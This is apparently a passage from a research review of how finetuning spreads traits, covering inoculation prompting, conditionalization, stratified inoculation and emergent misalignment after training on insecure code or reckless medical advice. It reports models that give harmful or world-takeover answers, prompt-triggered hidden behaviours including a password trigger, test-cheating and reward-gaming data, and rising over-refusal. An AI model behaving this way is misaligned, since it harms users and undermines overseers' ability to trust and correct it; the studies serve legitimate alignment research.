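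The Bob prompt worked about as well as "You always speak in Spanish." The Alice prompt's effect was in the expected direction but much weaker. The average log-probability of the ordinary Spanish answers rose, then levelled off at around −5, which is a probability of about 0.67%. Successful inoculation against capitals should make these answers almost certain.

Tan and colleagues call the results inconsistent and do not explain the difference. The first stage may have linked Alice to capitals less firmly than Bob to Spanish, so that capitals were still surprising after "You are Alice." Measuring how often each name produced its trait at the end of the first stage would test this. A low score for "Agua" would also be expected from a model that had learned both traits.

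A second version of the experiment used only languages and gave a clearer result. Alice spoke German and Bob spoke Spanish, and the second stage trained the model on German replies. When those replies followed "You are a helpful assistant.", Bob started speaking German too. When they followed "You are Alice." or "You always speak German.", Bob kept speaking Spanish.

Tan's group then skipped the first stage and trained the original model on German replies after "You are Alice." The model then spoke German as Bob too. The words "You are Alice." were therefore not enough to confine the German to Alice, and the link between Alice and German seems to have mattered. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because without the first stage the model had no habit of speaking Spanish as Bob. "You are Alice." and "You are Bob." are also nearly the same sentence, so a habit tied to one could easily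 carry over to the other.

### Would any added prompt do?

A model trained with the same sentence in front of every example may tie everything it learns to that sentence. Removing the sentence would then weaken all the new behaviours, whether or not the sentence mentioned them. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a research post on an online forum, calls this conditionalization and argues that it explains part of the published effect of inoculation.

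Tan's Qwen experiment is open to this objection. The run without inoculation used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." in training and in one of the tests. The inoculated runs were trained with one system prompt and tested with another, so the comparison changes both the inoculation and whether the training and test prompts match.

In terms of Ren and Sutherland's formula, inoculation reduces the error for one trait, while conditionalization reduces the similarity between training and test prompts, which affects all traits. Suppose only 60% of each rise in log-odds in the example above carries over to the test prompt. Capitals then rise by 6 instead of 10 and end at +1, a probability of 73%, while Spanish ends at about 2%. Tan and colleagues found roughly this pattern in GPT-4.1, with weakened capitals and almost no Spanish.

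The post repeats seven experiments from Tan's and Wichers's groups and adds two controls. One replaces the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." If conditionalization is at work, the irrelevant sentence should also suppress the traits. The other control uses thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that the model cannot rely on one fixed wording. The table gives the post's own ratings of the evidence.

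| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation also weakens the wanted trait | Rephrasing restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Replies that game a stated grading rule | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
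| Code that cheats on tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic arguments | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The results for Spanish replies in capitals don't fully support either side. On UltraChat, the irrelevant prompts helped both traits spread rather than suppressing them, which contradicts the simple version of the objection. But the fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits, not only the one it named, and rephrasing it partly restored both. The amount of training data made no clear difference.

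Models may tie habits only to prompts that help them predict the reply, which could reconcile these results. A fact about Venus doesn't help, so the model can ignore it. The prompt "You always speak in Spanish." helps from the first training step, and the capitals may become tied to it along with the Spanish. The post similarly suggests that inoculation works by quickly setting up a conditional habit that mostly, but not only, involves the unwanted trait.

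Rephrasing is an imperfect control. It removes the fixed wording, but some rephrasings may also draw out the trait less strongly, which would weaken genuine inoculation. As noted in the post, its results cannot separate these two effects. Each point in its charts is also a single training run. In Tan's Qwen runs, the capitals instruction left 96% to 100% of replies in ordinary Spanish, so a fixed prompt does not always damage the other trait.

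A commenter on the joint announcement had earlier raised a version of this objection, suggesting that the prompt simply limits the scope of the training. One of the researchers replied that arbitrary prefixes had worked less well than inoculation prompts in their experiments, so the content of the prompt must matter. Tan and colleagues had a similar control in their work on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow finetuning on insecure code. A prompt that closely resembled a working inoculation prompt but did not mention the flaw in the code did not protect against it.

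In the discussion below the post, one reader wasn't surprised that an irrelevant sentence could act as a trigger, but was surprised that it could suppress misalignment while leaving the wanted trait largely intact. The reply was that the models in those experiments are trained directly on the wanted trait, while the misalignment is a side effect, and side effects may disappear first when the prompt changes. This explanation doesn't apply to Spanish and capitals, since the model is trained directly on both.

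The post concludes that most of inoculation's effect is genuine where the method works well, but that the share due to conditionalization varies too much between experiments to estimate. That seems right for Spanish and capitals. Conditionalization could explain why the wanted trait weakens, but it can't by itself explain why the two instructions have opposite effects on the same replies. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, blame the use of the same prompt on every example, because the data then never show that the wanted trait should appear without the prompt, or that the unwanted trait should not.

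### Which prompts bring the capitals back

Both accounts imply that an inoculated model may still have the unwanted habit and show it when a prompt resembles the training context. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models were finetuned on data that can lead them to identify as Hitler. They did so about 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt and never without it. Slight paraphrases of the prompt also triggered this behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights, which the developer removes after training to avoid such triggers.

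Kwon and colleagues asked which prompts revive suppressed capitals. They finetuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on GSM8K solutions in French, German, Italian and Spanish, all written in capital letters, and put "You always capitalize your responses." in front of every example. The learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of the one Tan's group used. They tested each model with 20 system prompts. Some only hint at capitals, such as "Write like an emergency alert system." and "Respond as a town crier calling news through the streets." Others forbid them, such as "Use lowercase only.", and a few are neutral.

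For each system prompt, they compared the model's internal state with its state during training. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Kwon's group recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reply and calculated

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)$$

where h(q,t) is the hidden state for question q under system prompt t, and μ is the average hidden state over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The questions in Q were different from those used to count capitals.

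This similarity predicted very well which prompts brought the capitals back. Its rank correlation with the share of capitalised replies, averaged over the four languages, was 0.90 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger. For similarity in meaning between each prompt and the inoculation prompt, as measured by a separate text model, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.19. They are probably negative because of prompts such as "Do not write in uppercase.", which are close in topic to the inoculation prompt but ask for the opposite. Simpler measures based on shared words had moderate positive correlations.

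The result fits Ren and Sutherland's formula. If training changes only a model's last layer, the formula measures the similarity between two prompts as the dot product of their hidden states, which is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors. Training should therefore affect a prompt more if its hidden state is close to those from training. In both models, the layers that gave the best correlations for capitals were close to the output. LoRA usually changes earlier layers as well, so the match is only approximate.

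The correlations may be somewhat too high, because Kwon's group chose the layer with the highest correlation, whereas there was no such choice to make for the text measures. With only 20 prompts, a few extreme ones could also strongly affect the results. More importantly, some of the prompts might produce capitals in a model that was never trained on this data, since real emergency alerts are often in capitals. The researchers compare prompts before and after finetuning for misalignment, but not for capitals. They also note that a correlation does not show that the hidden state causes the capitals to return. A direct test would be to shift the hidden state towards the training average while keeping a neutral prompt, and count the capitals.

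## Mixed training data: two languages, and small shares of one behaviour

Every reply in the capitalised Spanish data showed both traits, but most finetuning datasets are mixtures in which only some examples show a given trait. The number of examples with that trait that a model has trained on is the trait's share of the data times the batch size times the number of steps. With a 5% share, a batch size of 32 and 200 steps, that is 0.05 × 32 × 200 = 320 examples out of 6,400. The average batch contains 1.6 of them, and about one batch in five contains none.

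The 320 examples can include repeats. If the dataset has only 64 examples of the trait, the model trains on each one five times.

### Speed and final rate

The mixture also affects where training ends. Spanish and capitals can both reach 100% when they share every example, because each example makes both more likely. Two languages in separate examples compete, because a French reply makes Spanish less likely. Suppose that a share q of the replies is Spanish, the rest are French, and nothing in the prompts indicates which language will follow. If the model currently answers in Spanish with probability p, the error term in Ren and Sutherland's formula gives each Spanish example an upward push of 1 − p and each French example a downward push of p. The two balance when

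$$q(1-p) = (1-q)\,p, \quad \text{that is, when } p = q.$$

The model ends up reproducing the proportions in its training data. If 5% of the training replies to a set of prompts are in Spanish, longer training shouldn't raise the model's rate of Spanish replies to those prompts much above 5%.

But if the Spanish replies always follow Spanish questions, the model can learn to answer nearly all Spanish questions in Spanish, even if they make up only 5% of the data. If only the number of Spanish examples matters, this takes about 20 times as many steps as training with Spanish in every example. Optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients, might reduce that number. A trait's share of the whole dataset therefore mainly affects how fast the model learns it, while how often the finished model shows the trait depends more on its share among prompts that the model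 processes similarly.

### Half Spanish, half French

Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic problems, half with Spanish solutions and half with French. On UltraChat prompts, the finished model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. This is close to the even split in the training data, as expected when an English question doesn't indicate which of the two languages to use.

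The lean towards Spanish may not be chance, since the standard error for 100 replies is about 5 points. GPT-4.1 might have leaned towards Spanish in general conversation before finetuning, and training on arithmetic might have only partly corrected this. Either way, the lean is small, since a rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.4 and finetuning can move a trait's log-odds by several units.

The researchers then inoculated the Spanish half of the data by putting "You always speak in Spanish." before the Spanish examples, and left the French ones without a system prompt. The resulting model never answered the test prompts in Spanish. When they inoculated the French half instead, the model never answered in French.

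This result is weaker evidence about how inoculation works than the one for Spanish in capitals, although it looks stronger. The inoculation prompt came before the Spanish examples but not the French ones, so a model that had merely learned which language goes with which prompt would also answer in French when the prompt is missing. An irrelevant sentence before the Spanish examples, such as a fact about Venus, might have worked just as well. With Spanish in capitals, the inoculation prompt came before every example, so the model couldn't use it to tell the examples apart.

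The experiments on GPT-4.1 tested only finished models. The checkpoint evidence comes from the German and Spanish mixture on Qwen2.5-7B, where the language without an inoculation prompt became highly probable in fewer than 50 steps. Half of the examples were in that language, so the model had seen at most 100 to 400 of them by then, with none repeated. At a 5% share, the same number of examples would take ten times as many steps, or up to 500.

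### How many examples change the language of replies

Researchers have previously studied how little data it takes to make a chatbot answer in the user's language. Models pretrained mostly on English often reply in English to questions in other languages, such as German, if developers finetune them only on English conversations.

In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) started with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 of them for each language they added (Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French). They finetuned Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data were over 90% English, on each version of the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the helpfulness of replies to 300 prompts in each of 16 languages on a six-point scale. The researchers gave any reply in the wrong language the lowest score.

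For languages with a fair amount of pretraining data, helpfulness rose significantly with the first 200 non-English conversations and levelled off once the dataset contained three languages. Languages absent from the finetuning data did about as well as those in it. The model seems to have learned a general rule, to reply in the language of the prompt, rather than a separate habit for each language. But in languages that were rare in Llama 2's pretraining data, such as Icelandic, replies were mostly nonsense, even though a language detector identified them as the right language.

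An English instruction could still lead the models to reply in English. In a second task, sentence simplification, the models did worse when the instruction was in English and only the sentence was in the target language than when the whole prompt was in the target language. The score combines quality with the share of replies in the right language, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from replies in English.

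The model got more training on Spanish than the figure of 200 conversations suggests. Kew and colleagues trained it for 2,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences, or 128,000 sequences in all. If each sequence held one conversation, the model went through the dataset about 40 times and saw about 8,000 Spanish conversations, counting repeats. The researchers tested no number of Spanish conversations between zero and 200, so fewer distinct ones might have been enough.

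A month later, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, reported substantial gains from only 40 non-English examples. They finetuned Google's PaLM 2-S on more than 4,000 instructions and replies. The 40 examples made up 1% of these and covered 11 languages, with about four examples per language. To measure the gains, they used a larger PaLM 2 model to compare the replies with those of a model finetuned entirely in the test language. In a second experiment, results also improved in languages outside the finetuning data.

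However, PaLM 2-S needed no examples to learn to reply in the user's language; the 40 examples improved the quality of its answers. When Shaham and colleagues finetuned it on a single language, it consistently answered in the language of the instruction, whichever language they had used for training. They suggest that this comes from pretraining on hundreds of languages.

The number of examples needed therefore depends on what the model already does. Tan's models had to answer English questions in German or Spanish instead of the language of the question, and still needed no more than a few hundred examples. Kew's and Shaham's groups tested only finished models, so their results don't show how early in training the response language changed.

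### A small set of clean examples

In Tan's French and Spanish mixture, half of the examples had no system prompt, so the data showed what the model should do without one. Standard inoculation data does not show this. To fix that flaw, Dymkiewicz and colleagues (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) developed stratified inoculation, which adds a few clean examples that show only the wanted trait.

They tested it on five pairs of traits, with three training runs for each.

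| Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Model |
|---|---|---|
| French | All capitals | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Introducing itself as an assistant | Flattery | Mistral Small 3.2, 24B |
| Statements of confidence | Poetic prose | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Historical context | Dangerous advice on extreme sports | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Technical terms | Risky financial advice | OLMo 2 32B |

Each training set has 5,000 positions. In the main condition, 3,750 of these hold examples that show both traits, each following the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 hold clean examples, but only 250 of these are distinct, so the model sees each about five times. The clean examples make up 5% of the source data and 25% of the training positions. They are split equally among four kinds of prompt. For French in capitals, these include "Please act as a supportive assistant", a fact about snow leopards, a request for lowercase letters,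 and the inoculation prompt with an order to disobey it.

The researchers measured leakage, the average rate of the unwanted trait under prompts that don't ask for it. They also measured retention of the wanted trait under ordinary prompts, on a scale from 0 for the model before finetuning to 1 for a model trained on 5,000 clean examples. Averaged over the five pairs, stratified inoculation reduced leakage to the level of models trained only on clean examples, while standard inoculation left substantial leakage. Retention was also higher with stratified inoculation than with standard inoculation, and approached 1.

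A further comparison varied the prompts while keeping the examples and their frequencies fixed. Placing the clean 5% after a single neutral prompt instead of the inoculation prompt greatly improved retention but reduced leakage only modestly. Using all four kinds of prompt reduced leakage further, including under kinds of prompt held out of training.

When clean data made up 1% to 5% of the source data, repeating the clean examples more often generally reduced leakage but didn't reliably improve retention, which took more distinct examples. Fifty examples may therefore be enough to teach a model where to avoid capitals, but too few to teach it how to reply well in French to many kinds of questions.

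Mistakes in sorting the data also had unequal effects. If a filter wrongly labels 10% of the supposedly clean positions, 125 examples with both traits follow ordinary prompts. These are 2.5% of the training data but 10% of the examples with ordinary prompts, and by the balancing argument the 10% is what should matter. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that leakage rose steadily with this kind of error. The opposite error, putting clean examples after the inoculation prompt, did little harm, although the same error rate affects three times as many positions. It even made the unwanted trait less common after the inoculation prompt, as expected if the trait's rate under each kind of prompt follows its share of the training examples with that kind of prompt. It is therefore safer to inoculate any example that might contain the unwanted trait.

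After stratified inoculation, the inoculation prompt still triggers the unwanted trait. To restrict this, the researchers added a rare token as a password to the examples with both traits, and put some clean examples after the same prompt with a wrong password or none. The unwanted trait then appeared far more often with the correct password, which a developer could block in a product. But in some of the five settings, the password brought back part of the trait even after a neutral prompt.

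All of these results come from models that had finished SFT, in settings where the researchers had a clean version of every reply. Real data may not separate so neatly, and a real filter would probably make systematic mistakes rather than random ones.

### A 5% share in reinforcement learning

When 5% of the replies in an SFT dataset show a trait, training on the other 95% can make the model less likely to show it. In RL, the model has no fixed replies to imitate, so training on the rest of the data discourages the trait only where it lowers reward. In principle, a small share of the data could therefore change the model's behaviour on all prompts.

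In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a realistic RL run. The data consists of conversations written by a language model. They test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, including health and law. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good reply. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good reply retracts the claim.

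The conversations made up 5% of the training data, and OpenAI's standard RL mixture made up the other 95%. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute, on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the model trained on the traits scored 0.607 on average and the comparison model scored 0.406. On 53 other evaluations of honesty, safety, health advice and similar matters, the model trained on the traits did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

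Two runs tested whether the gains came from training on the same topics as the evaluations. A model whose 5% contained only health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, against 0.136. A model whose 5% contained no health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

Another control kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. In RL, these conversations, which made up 5% of the prompts, therefore had little effect without a reward for the trait. SFT needs no separate reward because the replies that the model learns to reproduce already show the trait.

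Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested the models during training and plotted many of the scores over the 200-step run, but their numerical comparisons are for the end of the run. They do not give the batch size. If each step used 32 conversations, the 5% share would come to 320 conversations, but a large company's batches are probably bigger, and RL often samples several replies to each prompt. The result therefore doesn't establish that 320 examples are enough.

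OpenAI built the model, wrote the trait data and designed many of the evaluations. Outsiders could not repeat the comparison without OpenAI's standard RL data and internal tests. The 53 evaluations also overlap in what they measure, and scores on such evaluations tend to rise and fall together across OpenAI's models, according to the paper, so the 44 gains are not all independent confirmations.

The error bars cover variation between samples but not between training runs, and two runs can differ by chance, as Zhao and colleagues found with their 80 copies of a small model. The trait model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, which is surprising because only 5% of its training data was conversations about honesty and caution. The traits might help with coding, or the two runs might have differed for unrelated reasons. Several runs of each kind would help to separate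 these explanations.

Refusals account for some of the gains. The trait model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chats. In a test of how models handle users who rely on them emotionally, refusals rose from 7% to 40%. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers kept only the questions that both models had answered. The trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measure the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain is about 0.06, and the models barely differed on those that test for scheming and for deception in the model's written reasoning.

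The trait model also degraded less when the researchers later finetuned it on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model trained without any RL. The comparison therefore can't show whether the beneficial traits or simply the longer training made the difference, as the researchers acknowledge.

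## Training on insecure code: a narrow skill first, broad misalignment later

Spanish and capitals spread to new prompts, but both traits were visible in the training replies. Emergent misalignment is stranger because the model picks up a trait that none of the training replies openly shows. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that after GPT-4o was finetuned to write insecure code, some of its answers to unrelated questions expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

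### Harmful answers to unrelated questions

The training prompts are ordinary programming requests, and the replies contain security flaws without a warning to the user. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the user asks for a function that fetches alerts from a web address. The reply includes a check that should accept only the company's own domain, mycompany.com, but would also accept evilmycompany.com, which anyone could register.

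Betley's group asked the finetuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for and what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, but the researchers had picked these questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the better guide to how far the trait spreads. A control model finetuned on secure code did not show the effect.

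Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The effect varied widely by question. When asked for its wish, the insecure model had an average alignment score of 66 out of 100, compared with 98 for the control. When the user complained of boredom, the insecure model scored 95 and the control scored 97.

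Betley's group also plotted the probability of misaligned answers against the training step. They compared the emergence of misalignment to grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. If the comparison holds, misalignment should appear well after the model has learned to write insecure code.

### Looking for an abrupt change

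Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training. A steep rise in the misalignment rate would be weak evidence of a sharp transition, because the rate also climbs steeply when its log-odds rise steadily, so they also looked for a change in the weights.

They made the weights easier to follow by using the smallest possible LoRA adapter, in which a pair of vectors determines the whole trained change. They looked for a spike in the size of the gradient and for a sharp turn in the path of a vector v. To find a turn at step t, they compared the vector's position five steps earlier and five steps later:

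$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a dataset of risky financial advice from Turner's group. They saw the vectors turn at about step 200 but couldn't link the turn to the misalignment rate. When they continued training on good advice and on bad advice again, the vectors turned many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

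This casts doubt on the turn as a warning sign, but it doesn't refute the original finding. Rao and colleagues tested one model on one dataset. As written, their comparison also matches the turn in the smallest adapter with misalignment rates from a run with a larger adapter. A vector could also change direction some time before it is long enough to affect many replies.

Scoring fixed replies is another way to look for early change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three models finetuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which gave misaligned answers in 27% to 35% of samples. It also measures how finetuning changed the log-likelihood of a fixed misaligned reply relative to an aligned reply to the same prompt. The relative log-likelihood of the misaligned reply rose in 149 of 150 comparisons on the main set of pairs and in 27 of 30 on a smaller validation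 set. The main set came from selected outputs of the medical model, which favours this result. Even so, this measure would be worth tracking from the first checkpoint, because it shifted on nearly every pair in models that usually still answer acceptably.

### Skill and misalignment over 40 steps

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the two changes directly. They finetuned 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which takes about 40 steps. They trained nearly every model twice, with different random seeds, and matched each run with a control trained on secure code. They report saving a checkpoint every five steps, although the safe steps in their main results are all multiples of four.

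To measure misalignment, they wrote 240 sentence beginnings, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and sampled three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They counted a run as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than the secure-code control's. A comparison with the original model would have been less informative, because finetuning on harmless data can also lower the score.

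They measured the skill on held-out coding tasks with the same kinds of flaw. If C is the security score of the model's code, then

$$\text{skill learned} = \frac{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{end}}} \times 100\%$$

so 100% means that the model writes code as insecure as at the end of the run.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. Three other models did so in one run each, for a total of seven affected runs. For each affected run, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control.

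| Model | Run | Last safe step | Examples seen by then | Skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 4,096 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill at the last safe checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein write that early stopping works across all four model families. However, the affected runs come from only three, because no GPT-OSS model became misaligned on this test.

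They conclude that misalignment results from training past the point where the model has learned its task. The skill fairly clearly comes first, but misalignment can still appear early in training. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, it appeared after about a fifth of the steps.

Broad misalignment could appear after the coding skill even if the later steps teach nothing different. By Ren and Sutherland's formula, the same updates should change the skill faster than answers to prompts about wishes or power, because those prompts are less like the training data. Misaligned answers are also too rare at first for 720 completions to show their early rise.

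### How safe is a safe checkpoint?

A checkpoint counted as safe if the comparison with its control gave a p-value of at least 0.05, so a safe checkpoint could still have differed from its control without the test detecting it. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended 1.34 points below its control on the ten-point scale but counted as unaffected because its p-value was 0.205. Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a smaller gap of 1.02 points because its scores were less noisy.

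The researchers also worked backwards from the end of each run and took the latest checkpoint that passed. With several checkpoints to choose from, one could pass because its sampled completions happened to be good. Sampling a second set of completions from only the chosen checkpoint would be a simple check.

A model can also be safe on one test but not on another. TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 13 runs did significantly worse on it than their controls. In 11 of these, the last safe checkpoint had learned 99% of the skill on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost from the start. One was the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table above, where the last safe checkpoint for truthfulness was step 3, with 5.9% of the skill learned. Stopping that run at step 36, based on the alignment test, would produce a model significantly less truthful than its control.

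OpenAI's finetuning service provides no checkpoints from within a run, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early and instead lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of the skill, and the gap between it and its control shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. If each update shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, the whole run moves the weights about as far as the first 3% of a run at the default rate, so it may have worked in the same way as early stopping.

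### Bad medical advice leaves much less room

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice in place of insecure code. All 12 models became misaligned, including those with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Eleven had a safe checkpoint, but it came between steps 1 and 4, after at most 512 examples, and none had learned 90% of the task by then. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint.

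The paper compares the average share learned before misalignment, 93% for code and 38.6% for medicine, but these figures come from different measures. The code figure is a score on a skill test, while the medical figure is a share of the total fall in training loss, and a model may master a skill long before its loss stops falling. Comparing step counts is fairer, and by that measure too, misalignment comes much sooner with medical advice.

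This is partly because the medical data and the alignment test overlap. Several of the test's categories concern harm and human safety, so a model that has learned to give reckless advice to patients will score badly even if it has learned nothing more general. Truthfulness is further from the training task and again fell later. It declined in seven of the 12 models, and four of the six with a safe checkpoint had reached at least 90% of the fall in loss by then.

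Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that similarity to the training prompts matters. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before any finetuning, they measured how far the model's internal state on each prompt was from its average state on the training prompts. They then finetuned the model, scored its answers for "evilness" and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, meaning that prompts closer to the training prompts tended to get more evil answers. Before finetuning, the correlation was close to zero.

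The correlation for single prompts would be lower, because averaging over groups removes noise. The researchers also used the layer that gave the best result. In the advice datasets, the nearest prompts tended to be the most open-ended, so the correlation may partly reflect the greater room these prompts leave for a harmful answer. That objection does not apply to insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

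They also changed the format of the data while keeping its content. In one version, a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a request for a function that returns the answer. Presenting the content as code rather than advice lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. The test questions are conversational, so this fits the idea that finetuning most affects prompts similar to the training data. It may also explain why Schreiber and Goldstein had more time to stop training with insecure code, and why most of their models were never affected.

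### Misalignment and training loss

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe a more gradual process. They finetuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. There were some fluctuations, and in some cases the loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

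They also tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could teach the task with less misalignment, and found that the schedule made little difference at the same training loss. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest advantage was small, and it shrank as they sampled more answers, as one would expect if it were noise.

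A logarithmic relation between loss and misalignment also produces a delay, so this does not necessarily contradict the claim that misalignment comes only after the task is learned. If the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and each halving adds a third of the final misalignment, the first halving accounts for more than half of the drop in loss but only a third of the misalignment.

| Training loss | Share of the fall in loss | Share of final misalignment |
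|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

In the medical runs, the last safe checkpoint came, on average, after 38.6% of the fall in loss. Under the logarithmic relation, the model would have about 20% of its final misalignment at that point, which a significance test could easily miss. The medical results are therefore compatible with the logarithmic relation.

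The insecure-code results are harder to fit. When the loss has completed 93% of its fall, the model in this example would already have 81% of its final misalignment, which a test should detect. Both findings can hold if the skill levels off well before the loss does. This is plausible, because a model may reliably insert security flaws while still learning the exact wording of the training code. Plotting skill, loss and misalignment for the same checkpoints would show whether the skill does level off first.

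The remaining disagreement is whether there is any safe period. Schreiber and Goldstein's chart of one DeepSeek-V3.1 run shows a gap that stays near zero until step 8 and then declines sharply. The logarithmic relation, however, implies that misalignment starts building as soon as the loss falls. The two or three checkpoints before step 8 are too few and too noisy to distinguish a true zero from a slow start. Zhang's group also used smaller models and ran the schedule tests on financial advice, so neither result rules out the other for a large model trained on code.

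### What early stopping can promise

Early stopping can work when the desired skill levels off quickly and the unwanted trait appears only on prompts unlike the training data. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 across models, and two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their random seed were safe until steps 24 and 12. A developer therefore has to test every run rather than stop at a fixed step, and needs a control run to tell misalignment from the ordinary effects of finetuning.

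The early-stopped model still writes insecure code, which the researchers count as a success because it is the task in these experiments. A developer whose data contained security flaws by accident would want to remove the flaws as well as the misalignment, but early stopping retains nearly all of them.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it. They gave two models system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour and counted completions with an alignment score of 3 or less.

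| Model and system prompts | Secure-code control | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, "malicious", "evil" and "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The early-stopped DeepSeek model was closer to its control, whereas the early-stopped Qwen model was closer to the fully trained one. They conclude that early stopping prevented misalignment in DeepSeek and only suppressed it in Qwen. The Qwen result resembles what Tan and colleagues found for inoculation, which also left a trait that the right prompt could bring back. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret because, when prompts mentioned code, the control gave misaligned completions 60% to 64% of the time, more often than the early-stopped model did.

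Longer training can also undo other safeguards. During finetuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) limits changes to internal features associated with misalignment. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued for several.

### Training a trait out and in again

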